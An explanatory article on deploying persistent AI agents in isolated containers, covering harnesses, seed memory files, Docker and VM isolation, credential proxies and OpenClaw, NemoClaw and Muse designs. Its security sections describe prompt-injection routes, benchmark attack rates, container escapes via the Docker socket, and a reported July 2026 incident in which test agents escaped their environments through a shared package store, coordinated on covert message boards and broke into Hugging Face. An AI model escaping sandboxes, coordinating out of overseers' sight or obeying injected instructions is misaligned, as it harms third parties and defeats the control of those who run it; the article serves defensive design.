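# AI agents in isolated containers with starting memories and lasting identities: how they are deployed and what makes them safe or unsafe

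## What a persistent AI agent in a container consists of

A persistent AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can use tools and act over many steps. It keeps its name, files and accounts from one day to the next. People use these agents to answer mail, keep calendars, book travel, pay for things and write code, often while nobody is watching. Many platforms start each agent in a container, a group of processes with its own view of files, the network and running programs. The container shares the kernel (the core of the operating system) with the machine underneath. Before the first run, someone writes text into the agent's memory. They then connect the agent to mailboxes and phone numbers, and sometimes give it access to money.

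A container largely protects the computer it runs on from the agent inside, but it does little to protect anything else. An agent with access to a mailbox can write to anyone from inside even the tightest container, without breaking out, because its owner deliberately gave it permission. Most of the harm such an agent can do comes through permissions of this kind.

### Why the model keeps nothing, and what the harness adds

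A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure that uses them to continue a piece of text, called the prompt. Training sets the weights and ordinary use does not change them, so the model retains nothing from one call to the next. A chatbot seems to remember the start of a conversation only because the program around it resends the earlier messages with each new one.

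That surrounding program is the harness. It assembles the prompt, runs the actions and stores the results. Write M for the model and x₁ for the first prompt. The model returns y₁ = M(x₁). If y₁ contains a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that requests an action such as opening an attachment, the harness carries out the action and gets a result r₁. It then builds a longer prompt,

x₂ = x₁ + y₁ + r₁,

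where the plus signs mean joining texts end to end, and calls the model again. The loop stops when the model returns text without a tool call. The model needs no memory of step three to produce step four, since the prompt for step four contains a record of step three. Nor does the model itself open or send anything. It produces a request, and the harness either acts on the request or refuses.

Messages can arrive while the loop is running. The documentation of OpenClaw, an open-source harness for personal agents, describes a mode that adds such a message to the current run, but only after the harness has finished every tool call in the model's latest reply. In this mode, if an owner writes "stop" in the middle of a step, the model receives the message only after that step's actions are finished.

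The harness needs files to carry information from one task to the next. OpenClaw keeps a folder of plain text files that anyone can edit, including separate files for operating instructions, persona and tone, the agent's name, and facts about the user. On the first turn of a new session, the harness copies their contents into the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the conversation. It skips blank files, shortens long ones and puts a marker where a file is missing. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, an account by Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University that runs several of these agents, also describes dated daily notes, from which the agent occasionally moves the lasting points into a long-term memory file.

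Other harnesses handle memory differently. Memoh, a self-hosted platform, extracts facts from every turn of a conversation and stores them as separate records. When a new message comes in, it searches the records and inserts the most relevant ones into the prompt. Either way, the model receives its past as text in a prompt and has no independent recollection to check that text against.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) describes "Active Memory" as its October models' ability to carry what matters to a person across conversations. If the models' weights are fixed, software outside the model has to store those details and return them to it, so the phrase most plausibly describes a model trained to use stored text.

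A message can start the agent's loop, and so can a heartbeat, a timed wake-up that lets the agent act without a message from anyone. At Bau Lab, the harness sends a heartbeat about every 30 minutes, and the agent then checks mail and calendars, does maintenance, or starts a conversation with someone. The lab reports that when an e-mail connection crashed, its agents logged in again and updated their settings at 3 a.m. without being asked. Between wake-ups, the harness waits, no model call runs, and the agent consists of files that hold its memory and a few open accounts.

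### The parts, in the order of their creation

A deployment has seven parts:

1. The container comes first, because the agent needs a place to run commands apart from other agents and from the host's own files.
2. A persistent volume, which is storage that survives when the platform stops or replaces the container, holds whatever has to last.
3. Seed memory is text that someone writes into the agent's memory before its first run, such as its role, its history and facts about its owner.
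4. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to accounts and services, and with them the agent first gains power over things outside the container.
5. Message channels, such as a mailbox, WhatsApp or a phone line, carry requests in and answers out, for strangers as well as for the owner.
6. Tools are the actions that the harness will run at the model's request, from reading a file to making a payment.
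7. The schedule, made up of heartbeats and of jobs with a fixed time, starts the loop when nobody has written.

Real set-ups are less orderly, and they change after the owner configures them. In Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, the journalist Deni Ellis Béchard describes choosing a name ("Cy"), a personality and a tone for his agent, then a model, and then connecting WhatsApp and Telegram. Later he told the agent to install whatever software it needed to make phone calls, and it phoned him as he was finishing the article. The agents at Bau Lab lacked e-mail at first, so they installed a program that connects to Proton Mail, configured it and wrote down the steps for later use. An owner's first-day list of the agent's tools and channels can therefore go out of date.

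In practice, it is mainly the volume that persists, rather than the container. After their virtual machine (a software emulation of a whole computer) restarted, the same agents found that libraries their browser needed were missing, presumably because they had been stored outside the storage that survived. The agents reinstalled the libraries and wrote a start-up script to do so in future. Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, seems to work similarly. XenoSpectrum's *MetaのAI「Muse」は一人1台のクラウドPCで動く* (2026) reports that a user's files remain although the same machine does not run the whole time.

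Much of "an agent in a container" is outside the container, almost always including the model. According to Tom's Hardware's *Meta Muse runs agents on AMD EPYC Turin hosts*, two users got Muse to describe its machine, and it reported two processor cores and 8 GB of memory, with the model on separate servers. An agent's answers about its own hardware are weak evidence, but Meta's engineering account, *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), confirms that the user's machine sends data out for inference (the running of the model).

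Platforms also differ in where they run the harness. According to Sheasha, Muse's harness runs inside a container with the user's working files, while the real credentials stay in services outside it. The container runs in a virtual machine that belongs to one user. In Memoh, the loop runs in a central server process, which sends commands to each bot's container and uses it as a workspace. An attacker who compromised a Muse container would therefore be in the same compartment as the harness, while one who compromised a Memoh container would be in a workspace separate from it.

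### Four roles and two kinds of identity

Any such agent involves four parties. The owner is the person or firm that sets it up, administers it and can withdraw its permissions. A non-owner is anyone else who can send it a message, such as a colleague, a customer or a fraudster. The platform is the company or software project that hosts or provisions the agent, and the model provider supplies its language model.

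One party can hold several roles. Meta is both platform and model provider for Muse. Béchard owned his agent and ran it on his own computer, with OpenClaw as the platform and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, as the model provider. A message channel does not by itself distinguish the owner from other people, since everyone's messages arrive as text, which is presumably why OpenClaw's documentation strongly recommends that owners set a list of permitted WhatsApp senders. A public mailbox can hardly use such a list, because it has to accept messages from strangers.

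An agent's identity has two parts that are largely separate technically. Its inward identity is its name, persona and memory, all of which are text that the harness gives the model. Its outward identity is the accounts, addresses and credentials through which other people and systems interact with it. The model is part of neither. Two of the agents at Bau Lab, Doug and Mira, assist the same person and both run on Claude models, but they have different personas and jobs, and their separate files and accounts keep them distinct. A user's agent can also keep its name, memories and connected accounts while the provider replaces the model. Meta launched Muse on a model called Muse Spark, for example, and now plans to run more of it on the newer Muse Wonder models.

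Either identity can be lost without the other. If the memory files are copied into a new container without the credentials, the new agent has the same persona and can recount the same history, but it can't send e-mail. If the files are deleted but the mailbox stays connected, correspondents will go on writing to the same address, with no sign that the agent has lost its record of every earlier agreement. Outsiders see only the outward identity, which is also the one that can harm them and the one a container controls least.

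### From simulated characters to Muse

Seed memories began as a simulation technique. *Generative Agents*, a 2023 paper by Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford University and Google, described 25 characters living in a small game-like town. The researchers wrote one paragraph about each character's occupation and relationships, and the software split it at the semicolons into the character's first memories. The software also stored each character's later observations, summarised them and made plans. The characters had no accounts outside the game, so the harm a confused character could cause was largely limited to events within it, such as missing a party.

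The second step applied much the same idea to real computers. Early in 2026 an open-source project by the developer Peter Steinberger spread very quickly, first as Clawdbot, then as Moltbot after Anthropic objected that the name was too close to Claude, and a few days later as OpenClaw. Scientific American counted more than 116,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-hosting site GitHub, and an editor's note of 2 February 2026 already uses the name OpenClaw. Béchard stresses that OpenClaw is software around an existing model, not a new model. Many owners ran it on a small home computer that they left on day and night, so the agent was persistent but had no container unless the owner added one.

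Consumer companies followed within the year. Meta released Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. The Straits Times' *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails*, a Reuters report, describes Muse as modelled on OpenClaw and says that Meta put off the release in April to make the product more secure. Meta staff had used Muse since early 2026, according to Sheasha, and had found that letting software handle their inboxes unattended "didn't always work out as planned". Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) promises an agent that keeps working after the user closes the app and asks for approval before it sends an e-mail or buys something. Users can name it, give it an avatar and set how it communicates, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

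Muse may resemble OpenClaw even in its file names. *I asked Meta's Muse for its filesystem* (James, 2026) lists the text files James found when he had Muse export its own storage. They include SOUL.md, IDENTITY.md, USER.md, AGENTS.md and TOOLS.md, which are five of the six files in OpenClaw's documentation. The sixth is a first-run script that OpenClaw deletes after use. This is one user's export, so it is weak evidence on its own, but it fits the Reuters description.

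Muse's apparent continuity can also break down easily. According to internal posts that Reuters saw in the week of the launch, one employee asked Muse to watch a web page for tickets, but it stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes and ignored other errors without reporting them. Another employee, by contrast, called Muse the third participant in a honeymoon.

### An invented example: the invoice agent

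In this invented example, a six-person design firm sets up an agent to handle its invoices. The firm owns the agent and acts through one partner, who administers it. Her five colleagues can send it messages but can't change its permissions, so they count as non-owners, as do all clients and suppliers. A platform hosts the agent and buys model calls from a separate provider.

The agent has one container with a persistent volume and 6,000 tokens of seed files. A token is a word or part of one, so the files hold roughly 4,500 English words on the firm, its clients, its payment habits and the tone the agent should take. The agent also has a mailbox, a phone number, and a card limited to $300 a payment and $2,000 a month. A heartbeat starts the agent's loop every 30 minutes, or 48 times a day, and about 60 messages arrive each day. If each message starts its own run, the loop starts 108 times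 a day, or about 3,240 times in a 30-day month, which produces more records than anyone at a firm of six will read.

Suppose a supplier e-mails a bill for $240 of paper samples. The harness builds a prompt from the seed files, the tool descriptions and the e-mail. The model requests the attachment, and the harness opens it and adds its text to the prompt. Next the model requests the firm's project list, and then the payment, which is under the limit and goes through. It then requests a confirmation to the supplier and, after that, a new line in the memory file. The sixth call returns a closing sentence with no tool call, so the loop stops. Because the model keeps nothing between calls, the prompt included the seed files all six times, for a total of 36,000 tokens.

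Even if the bill was forged, the container worked as designed. The card limits the loss to $2,000 a month, which six payments of $300 and one of $200 would use up. The mailbox has no such limit, so the agent can use it to promise a client a discount, or send a stranger the client list, as often as the loop runs.

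## The container and what it isolates

Docker, the most widely used tool for running containers, turns a line of settings into restrictions on what the programs inside can reach and how much they can use. The design firm might start its invoice agent like this:

```
docker run --detach --name invoice-agent \
  --read-only --tmpfs /tmp \
  --user 1000:1000 --cap-drop ALL \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges \
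  --memory 2g --cpus 1 --pids-limit 512 \
  --mount type=volume,src=invoice-data,dst=/data \
  --env MAIL_KEY=placeholder-mail \
  --env HTTPS_PROXY=http://gatekeeper:8080 \
  --network agents-internal \
  --restart unless-stopped \
  invoice-agent:1.4
```

### What each setting permits

The last line names the image Docker starts from, a packaged set of files that holds the harness, its libraries and a minimal Linux system. These files appear to programs in the container as a complete disk. The setting `--read-only` stops programs from changing these files, and `--tmpfs /tmp` adds a scratch folder in memory that disappears when the container stops.

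Béchard's agent installed software for itself to make phone calls, which an agent under these settings can't do. The firm would have to build the software into a new image, which is slow, so owners are tempted to loosen the settings instead. According to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, a set-up command can install packages in its sandbox only if the owner gives up three protections by allowing a network connection, a writable disk and use of the root (administrator) account.

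By default, Docker then gives the container its own kernel namespaces, which are separate views of the machine. A command that lists running programs shows only the agent's own. The file tree consists of the image plus whatever the owner mounts into it, and the container has its own network address. The agent also runs as an ordinary user (`--user 1000:1000`) with none of the separate powers that make up the administrator's authority in Linux (`--cap-drop ALL`). With `no-new-privileges`, it can't regain those powers by starting a program that has them.

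The resource limits allow 2 GB of memory, one processor core and 512 simultaneous processes. NVIDIA (2026) sets the same process limit in NemoClaw, its open-source stack for always-on agents, to guard against programs that copy themselves endlessly. Such limits mainly protect other workloads on the same machine. They don't restrict model calls, because the model runs elsewhere, so an agent stuck in a loop could stay within all three limits and still use up the firm's monthly model budget.

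The `--mount` line attaches the persistent volume at `/data`. Only the files the agent writes there, mainly its memory files, survive when the container is replaced. Replacing the container therefore deletes a harmful program in `/tmp` but not a harmful sentence in `/data`.

The two `--env` lines set environment variables, named values that a program receives when it starts. One holds a placeholder where many owners would put the real mailbox key. The other holds the address of `gatekeeper`, a proxy (a program that forwards requests on behalf of others). The firm created the network `agents-internal` without a route to the internet, and the proxy is the only other machine on it. The proxy forwards requests to the model provider, the mailbox, the phone service and the card issuer, and refuses all others.

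Finally, `--restart unless-stopped` makes Docker restart the agent after a crash or a reboot, but not after someone has stopped it on purpose. The heartbeats depend on this. However, an agent that crashes because of a file in its volume will restart, read the same file and crash again. Stopping the container leaves the agent's accounts open, so it is only part of shutting an agent down.

### Containers, gVisor and small virtual machines

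All these restrictions depend on a kernel that the agent's programs also use. Whenever a program opens a file or a connection, it makes a system call, a request to the kernel. In an ordinary Docker container, those requests go to the host's kernel. A flaw in how the kernel handles a system call can give a hostile program control of the host and every other container on it.

gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel in between. This kernel is itself an ordinary program. It intercepts the agent's system calls, answers most of them itself and makes a much smaller set of calls to the host. An attacker would usually have to defeat gVisor first and then find a flaw in what remains. Firecracker, from Amazon, gives each workload a small virtual machine with a Linux kernel of its own, and the processor's virtualization features keep that kernel apart from the host's.

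| Type | Shared with the host | Start-up | Continuing overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker container | The entire kernel | Usually under a second | Very little |
| gVisor | The kernel, through a reduced set of calls | Similar to a container | Small for computation, larger for work with many files or connections |
| Firecracker | The hardware, and the host kernel behind a small monitor program | About 125 milliseconds | Under 5 MiB of memory for the monitor, plus the guest's own kernel and memory |

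The Firecracker figures are Amazon's long-standing design limits for a minimal guest system, and a harness with a browser takes longer to load in any of the three. Some vendors now promote how quickly an idle machine resumes rather than how quickly a new one starts. Unikraft's *Sandboxes* describes a small virtual machine that contains the whole OpenClaw harness, shuts down when idle and, according to the company, resumes in milliseconds.

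These startup delays hardly matter for a single agent. The invoice agent's loop starts up to 108 times a day, so even a fresh virtual machine for every run would add at most 108 × 0.125 = 13.5 seconds of waiting a day. Keeping the agent running while it is idle is more wasteful. If each run lasts a minute, the agent works for at most 108 of the day's 1,440 minutes, or 7.5%, so a platform with thousands of such agents saves a great deal by stopping them between runs.

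The choice depends mostly on who else uses the machine. A firm that runs one agent on a rented server risks only its own data, and the server is probably already a virtual machine. A platform that runs strangers' agents on one machine has a much stronger reason to give each its own kernel, as Meta does with Muse.

### Whether the harness runs inside

Systems differ in which parts of an agent run inside the container, a distinction owners often overlook when they say that an agent "runs in a sandbox". Muse runs both the harness and the tool calls in its container, while Memoh runs only the tool calls there, and the two arrangements fail in different ways.

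OpenClaw confines tool calls to a container. Its gateway, the long-running process that holds the channel connections and credentials, stays on the host and sends commands into the container. The build recipe in a later version of OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* has the container's main program sleep forever, so the container does nothing until the gateway sends it a command.

According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, sandboxing is off by default, and commands run on the gateway's machine without anyone's approval. The stated reason is that OpenClaw is by default a personal assistant for one trusted operator. If the owner turns the sandbox on, its default profile is strict. It has no network access, a read-only disk and no special privileges, and commands run as a non-administrator user.

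The owner also picks one of three modes. "Off" runs everything on the host, and "all" puts every session in a sandbox. "Non-main" leaves the main chat on the host and sandboxes the rest, including group chats. This last mode decides which sessions to confine by who is talking, which is a poor guide to where hostile text comes from. If the partner at the design firm pastes a forged invoice into her main chat, the forger's text reaches the one session whose commands run outside a sandbox.

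A separate setting, the scope, controls how many containers there are. By default, each agent gets its own. An owner can instead choose one container per session, or a single container for all sandboxed sessions (the shared scope). Suppose the firm adds a second agent that handles job applications. With the shared scope, commands run for the invoice agent could reach any applicants' files that the second agent left in the common workspace. The United Nations University (UNU) describes a related problem with OpenClaw's default session mode, which puts all conversations into one context. In a shared deployment, this makes one user's history, files and keys visible to another. Container settings can't fix this, because the conversations are mixed in the prompt.

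A third setting controls whether the sandbox can access the agent's workspace, which holds its memory files. The sandbox can have no access (the default), read-only access, or full access. There is also an "elevated" mode that runs commands outside the sandbox, so an owner has to check several settings together to know what a session can do. OpenClaw's `openclaw sandbox explain` command shows their combined effect.

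NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Architecture Overview* describes a design in which the complete agent runtime, or harness, runs inside a sandbox, and a separate gateway, OpenShell, stays outside it. The runtime can be OpenClaw. OpenShell holds the credentials and controls network connections, file access, the system calls processes can make, and the route to the model. It fixes the file and process rules when it creates the sandbox, but an operator can change the network and model rules while the agent runs.

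If only the tool calls are confined, a hostile command can't easily reach the gateway's credentials, but a flaw in the gateway gives an attacker the host. If the harness also runs inside the sandbox, the same flaw gives an attacker only the sandbox, though that includes the agent's memory and settings. Keeping the harness, commands and credentials in three separate places avoids both problems but leaves more parts to maintain. OpenClaw's cloud workers come close to this. They do a session's coding work on a throwaway machine whose credentials for reaching the gateway last ten minutes, and the gateway keeps the model keys and the permanent transcript.

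*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such designs help by running 406 attack tasks on OpenClaw, NemoClaw and SeClaw, a security-focused variant of OpenClaw, with five language models on each. Averaged over the models, attacks succeeded in 53.5% of tasks on OpenClaw, 51.7% on NemoClaw (about seven fewer tasks) and 34.9% on SeClaw. The choice of model mattered far more. On OpenClaw alone, the success rate ranged from 21.9% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 69.7% with GPT-5.4.

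One type of attack used a plugin, an extension that the gateway loads into its own process. Malicious plugins succeeded every time on OpenClaw and NemoClaw, whichever model was in use, because the plugin's code runs without passing through the model. They never succeeded on SeClaw, which doesn't load plugins of that kind. Much of SeClaw's advantage comes from lacking features like this one, so its users can do less with it.

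These results are weaker evidence against sandboxes than they look. The researchers simulated the outside services and sent no real network traffic, so a rule that blocks unknown destinations had little to block. They also say that the NemoClaw version they tested only added separate user accounts for the gateway and the tools, which is much less than NVIDIA's current documentation describes. The results do show that a boundary around processes rarely stops an attack that works through text. For example, an agent can obey an instruction hidden in a document and write a password into an e-mail without any process crossing a boundary.

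### Settings that undo the isolation

Professional developers get the basic settings wrong too. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues at IBM Research ran two penetration tests on commercial agent products in 2025 (*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, 2026). Starting from a written bug report, they managed to run their own commands in the container of an assistant that repairs software bugs. From there they could connect to an outside server and read internal cloud storage that held copies of other customers' code.

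The second product let users build their own agents. Its container had unrestricted outbound access, environment variables that revealed internal services, and storage that persisted after the session ended, so one user could come across another's files. The developers of the bug-repair assistant had assumed that their existing cloud set-up was secure enough because it had hosted other applications, but those applications didn't write and run new code in response to messages from strangers.

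Mounting the Docker socket in a container is probably the most dangerous single mistake. Programs use this file to control Docker, which normally runs with administrator rights on the host. A program that can write to it can escape its own container without exploiting any flaw, by having Docker start a new container with the host's entire disk attached. OpenClaw's gateway needs the socket to start its sandboxes, so an owner who moves the gateway into a Docker container for safety usually gives that container the socket too. Commands in the sandbox are then well confined, but the gateway has nearly full control of the host. In that case, it is better to run the gateway in a virtual machine.

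Broad mounts of host folders are a milder version of the same error. An owner who wants the agent to read one folder of invoices may mount the entire home directory, including saved passwords and keys. OpenClaw refuses to mount the Docker socket, system folders and common credential folders such as `~/.ssh` into its sandboxes. It checks each path again after following any links, so a link with a harmless name can't expose a forbidden folder. For other sensitive folders it recommends read-only mounts. These stop an agent from altering or deleting files such as invoices, but they do little to protect keys, which a thief only needs to read.

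Secrets in environment variables have a similar weakness, because every program the agent starts normally inherits them. OpenClaw's sandbox doesn't inherit the host's variables. But its documentation suggests that owners set the sandbox's own variables when a skill (an add-on set of instructions and scripts) needs a key, and any command in the sandbox can then read that key.

A proxy that holds the secrets solves this more thoroughly. In the invoice agent's container, the mailbox key is replaced by the text `placeholder-mail`. The agent sends a request containing this text, and the proxy checks the destination, replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request. For this to work, the agent's encrypted connection has to end at the proxy, which then opens a second one to the mail service. An attacker who copies every file and variable in the container gets only the placeholder,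 which is useless elsewhere.

NemoClaw works this way for model keys and for many of its tool connections. NVIDIA documents an exception for channels that a user pairs by scanning a QR code, such as WhatsApp, whose session credentials stay inside the sandbox. An intruder in the sandbox could presumably copy the session and write as the agent from another computer. Even when the proxy holds the key, it only prevents theft. While an attacker controls the agent, he can make it send requests, and the proxy will add the real key to each one.

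The proxy is also the natural place to control outbound traffic. NemoClaw blocks every destination that isn't on a list and shows each blocked request to a human operator, who can approve it. An approval lasts as long as the sandbox does and doesn't change the policy file. This is a sensible compromise, but an always-on agent does much of its work when no operator is available to approve requests.

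Such lists permit destinations that an agent needs but that thieves can also use to receive stolen data. NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant* (2026) names GitHub and the messaging service Telegram among the destinations that NemoClaw allowed by default in April. Anyone can open an account on either, and a list that permits GitHub doesn't by itself distinguish the firm's own project from an attacker's. In its security advice, NVIDIA treats each allowed endpoint as a possible way out for files, credentials and conversation history. NemoClaw can limit a rule to particular programs and paths on a site, which helps with GitHub. It would help much less with a mailbox, because every message uses the same path and only the recipient and the text differ.

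### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gives its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It was testing the agents' ability to exploit software flaws, with fewer safeguards than it applies to its public products. Each agent worked in what OpenAI describes as an isolated virtual computer in the cloud, and was supposed to have no internet access or contact with the other agents.

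They did have access to one shared service, an internal store of software packages they could install. The store was connected to the internet so that it could fetch the packages. Agents found that they could leave each other messages there, and later that they could use flaws in the store to reach the internet. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files, and finds that about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

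According to OpenAI, agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's internal messaging. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or products.

Impossible tasks seem to have driven much of this. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An agent that keeps trying when it has no legitimate way to succeed will probe its surroundings much more thoroughly than one that finishes and stops.

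Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed both the messages and some forbidden internet access. In early July, after heavy agent traffic caused an outage, engineers rebuilt the package store and wiped the message board without realizing what it was. The tests resumed, and by 8 July agents had set up another board. The alert that led OpenAI to uncover the activity came on 19 July, days after the intrusion into Hugging Face.

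The account of why isolation failed comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, notes in a summary with the same title that the investigators' remit did not cover how effective the safeguards were or how far the compromise extended. The case is also a poor guide to how an agent that pays invoices would behave, because the main model was an unusually persistent internal one and its assignment was to attack software. OpenAI also says that, in a later version of the test, models' rate of compromising infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and harness of its public product.

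Even if most harm passes through permissions, this case shows that technical barriers cannot be taken for granted. The agents defeated such barriers, and OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open ones, to have comparable abilities soon. Still, the agents in this case got out through a service they had permission to use. Giving each agent a separate kernel did not help once all the agents could reach the same store and the store could reach the internet.

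OpenAI says that under its new controls, compromising any single workload or supporting service should not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. This standard is hard for the design firm to meet because its `gatekeeper` proxy has an internet connection, holds every secret and accepts requests from the agent all day, which puts it in the same position as the package store. The proxy should therefore run on a separate machine, or at least in a separate container, with as few functions as possible, and the firm should install its security updates before any others. If several agents share one proxy, it should also store nothing that one agent can write and another can read.

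### What passes through a permitted connection

Suppose the firm runs the agent in a virtual machine, mounts only the invoice folder, keeps every key in the proxy and allows connections to only four destinations. It then receives the forged bill for $240 of paper samples.

The mail service and the card issuer are both on the list, so the bill reaches the agent, the proxy adds the real key to the agent's payment request, and the issuer pays. The proxy logs the request just as it logs that month's legitimate payments.

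A stricter network rule could stop this only by stopping the real bills as well. The proxy could check the payee against a list of known suppliers. That would be a good safeguard, but it is a rule about whom the firm pays and would work equally well without a container. Network rules have the same limit when an agent e-mails a client to promise a discount. The traffic is a few kilobytes sent to the firm's own mail provider, and whether the firm wanted to make the promise depends on what the agent believed when it wrote the e-mail.

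## Starting memories and the agent's persona

The invoice agent can only know about the design firm from the text in its prompt. Its model learned in training what an invoice is, but not which suppliers the firm pays late or who may offer a client a discount. An OpenClaw owner has to write those facts down in the files of the agent's workspace.

### The workspace, file by file

| File | Contents | How the text reaches the model |
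|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Operating rules and memory conventions | The harness puts it in the prompt |
| SOUL.md | Persona, tone and boundaries | The harness puts it in the prompt |
| IDENTITY.md | Name, "vibe" and emoji | The harness puts it in the prompt |
| USER.md | The owner's preferences, relationships and current projects | The harness puts it in the prompt, up to 4,000 characters |
| TOOLS.md | Notes on the local set-up | Older versions put it in the prompt; the current one uses a section of AGENTS.md instead |
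| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts and decisions | The harness puts it in the prompt of the owner's private main session |
| Dated files in memory/ | Each day's details | Today's and yesterday's load when the owner resets the chat; otherwise the agent has to search for them or open them |
| BOOTSTRAP.md | A script for the first run | The harness puts it in the prompt until the agent deletes the file |

OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* describes the current layout, while an older OpenClaw runtime page still lists TOOLS.md separately. In both versions the tool notes are only guidance, so the agent can still make payments if the firm deletes the line about the payment tool.

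The versions also disagree about when the harness inserts the files. OpenClaw's *Agent runtime* says it does so on the first turn of a new session, while OpenClaw's older *System prompt* says every turn. The model gets the text at every call either way, but the timing affects when an edit takes effect. If the harness keeps the first copy, a corrected payment rule does nothing until the next session, so an owner should start a new session after changing a rule, to be safe. langcraft-flux's *Workspace Structure*, an unofficial walk-through of the source code, describes a setting that controls this and gives "every turn" as its default.

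Bau Lab's *Self-Adapting AI Agents on OpenClaw* contradicts itself about how the agent receives SOUL.md. In one paragraph, the file is already in the prompt when the agent starts. In another, the agent opens it as its first action, following an instruction in AGENTS.md. OpenClaw's documentation supports the first account. The difference matters because a model that has to open the file itself may fail to do so, and would then run without its contents.

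When files exceed the length limits, the model gets a shortened copy with a marker, while the full text stays on disk. The current limits are 20,000 characters per file and 60,000 in total; the older per-file limit was 12,000. At roughly four characters to a token, the invoice agent's 6,000 tokens of seed files come to about 24,000 characters. They fit if they are split across four files of similar size, none of them USER.md. In a single AGENTS.md, they would lose about a sixth of their text, which might include the rule about discounts.

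OpenClaw keeps MEMORY.md out of group chats and other shared sessions to protect the owner's privacy. So if the harness handles a supplier's e-mail in a separate session, the agent may have its persona and operating rules but not the entry "we stopped buying from this supplier in May". The older version gave sub-agents (helpers that the agent starts for part of a task) even less, only AGENTS.md and TOOLS.md. A rule that has to apply everywhere therefore belongs in AGENTS.md.

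OpenClaw's *BOOTSTRAP.md template* is a script for the agent's first run. It tells the model that it has just woken up and should talk with its owner to settle on a name, a "nature", a tone and an emoji. The agent writes the answers into IDENTITY.md and USER.md, goes through SOUL.md with the owner, and then deletes the script. According to langcraft-flux, no code deletes the script, so this step depends on the model following the instruction. A firm that has written its own seed files can switch the script off. If a workspace that OpenClaw has seen before later disappears, the software does not restart the script on its own. This is sensible, because otherwise a lost disk could lead to a new agent with access to the old agent's mailbox.

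None of these files enforces anything. OpenClaw describes the safety text in its own system prompt as advisory and recommends tool policies, approvals and sandboxing for hard limits. Any instructions the owner adds must be advisory too. If the model ignored "Ask before paying more than $100", the card's $300 limit would still apply.

### Seed memories and how software finds them again

In the *Generative Agents* simulation, the character John Lin began as a paragraph about a pharmacy shopkeeper who loves to help people and lives with his wife and son. These first memories went into the same list, his "memory stream", as everything he later saw and heard in the game. The limited space in the prompt was therefore shared between what the researchers had written about him and what had happened to him.

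The list soon outgrows the prompt, and the software has to choose. Park and his colleagues gave each memory m a score:

score(m) = α₁ · recency(m) + α₂ · importance(m) + α₃ · relevance(m)

- Recency is 0.995^h, where h is the number of game hours since the character last retrieved the memory. It falls to 0.89 after a day and 0.43 after a week.
- Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives when the software stores the memory. Brushing one's teeth is near the bottom and a break-up near the top.
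- Relevance is the cosine similarity between two vectors, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of the memory and of the current situation. Texts on similar subjects have vectors that point in similar directions.

The software rescaled each component to a range of 0 to 1 and set all three weights α to 1. It then added as many of the highest-scoring memories to the prompt as would fit.

Suppose the invoice agent used this formula when the bill for paper samples arrived. A note that someone once forged this supplier's letterhead might score 0.1 for recency, 0.9 for importance and 0.7 for relevance, for a total of 1.7. Yesterday's note about an ordinary paper order might score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, for a total of 1.9. If there is room for only one note, the agent gets the one about the ordinary order. Retrieving a memory also resets its recency score, so memories that the software retrieves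 often stay easy to retrieve, while the rest become harder to retrieve.

Seed text also leaves gaps, which the model fills from its training. One character in the simulation had a neighbour named Adam Smith and described him as the author of *The Wealth of Nations*. An invoice agent whose files describe Jordan only as "from accounts" could similarly make up what Jordan has the authority to do.

Letta, a company that grew out of the 2023 Berkeley research project MemGPT, relies less on search. Its agents store memories in blocks, which are passages of text with a label, a description and a size limit. The harness includes the blocks in every prompt, so the agent doesn't have to search for them, and the agent changes them with editing tools. When a block is full, the agent has to decide what to drop, and if two agents share a block, each one's mistakes reach the other. Letta's *initializing-memory*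 (2026), a set of instructions for its coding agent, now organizes memory into files and reserves one folder for text that the model receives on every call. It warns the agent against compressing memory too much, because specific details are hard to recover.

OpenClaw uses both methods. It always keeps the core files in the agent's context, like memory blocks, and retrieves daily notes through a search that combines similarity of meaning with exact keyword matches.

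### How acquired memory joins the seed

An agent's own notes begin as details in the day's file. They can drop out of the prompt during a long conversation because a prompt has a maximum length. When a conversation approaches that limit, the harness replaces the older messages with a summary, a step called compaction. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* describes a precaution in which the harness runs a silent turn just before compaction to remind the agent to save anything important. During this turn, the agent can only add new text to the daily note, and the software rejects copied paragraphs.

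OpenClaw skips the silent turn when a session's sandbox has read-only access or no access to the workspace, but it still compacts the session. The sandbox has no access by default, so an owner who turns on OpenClaw's recommended isolation and changes nothing else also turns off this safeguard against forgetting. The transcript remains in a database, but the agent would have to know there was something to look for.

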